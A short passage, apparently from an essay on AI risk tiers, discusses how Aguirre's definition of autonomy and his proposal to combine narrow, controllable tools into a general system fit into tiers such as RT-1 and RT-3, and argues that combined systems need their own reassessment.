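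Aguirre's definition of autonomy partly allows for this, because it covers systems that people could easily make autonomous, so a capable chatbot may already belong in RT-3 before anyone gives it tools, if connecting them takes an afternoon. His proposal for combining narrow tools is harder to fit into the tiers. He suggests that several components, none of them close to AGI, could form a highly general and capable system that people can still monitor and control. Each component might be in RT-1 while the combined system had two or three strong properties. The combined system would therefore need its own assessment, and a new one whenever somebody added a component or widened its permissions.
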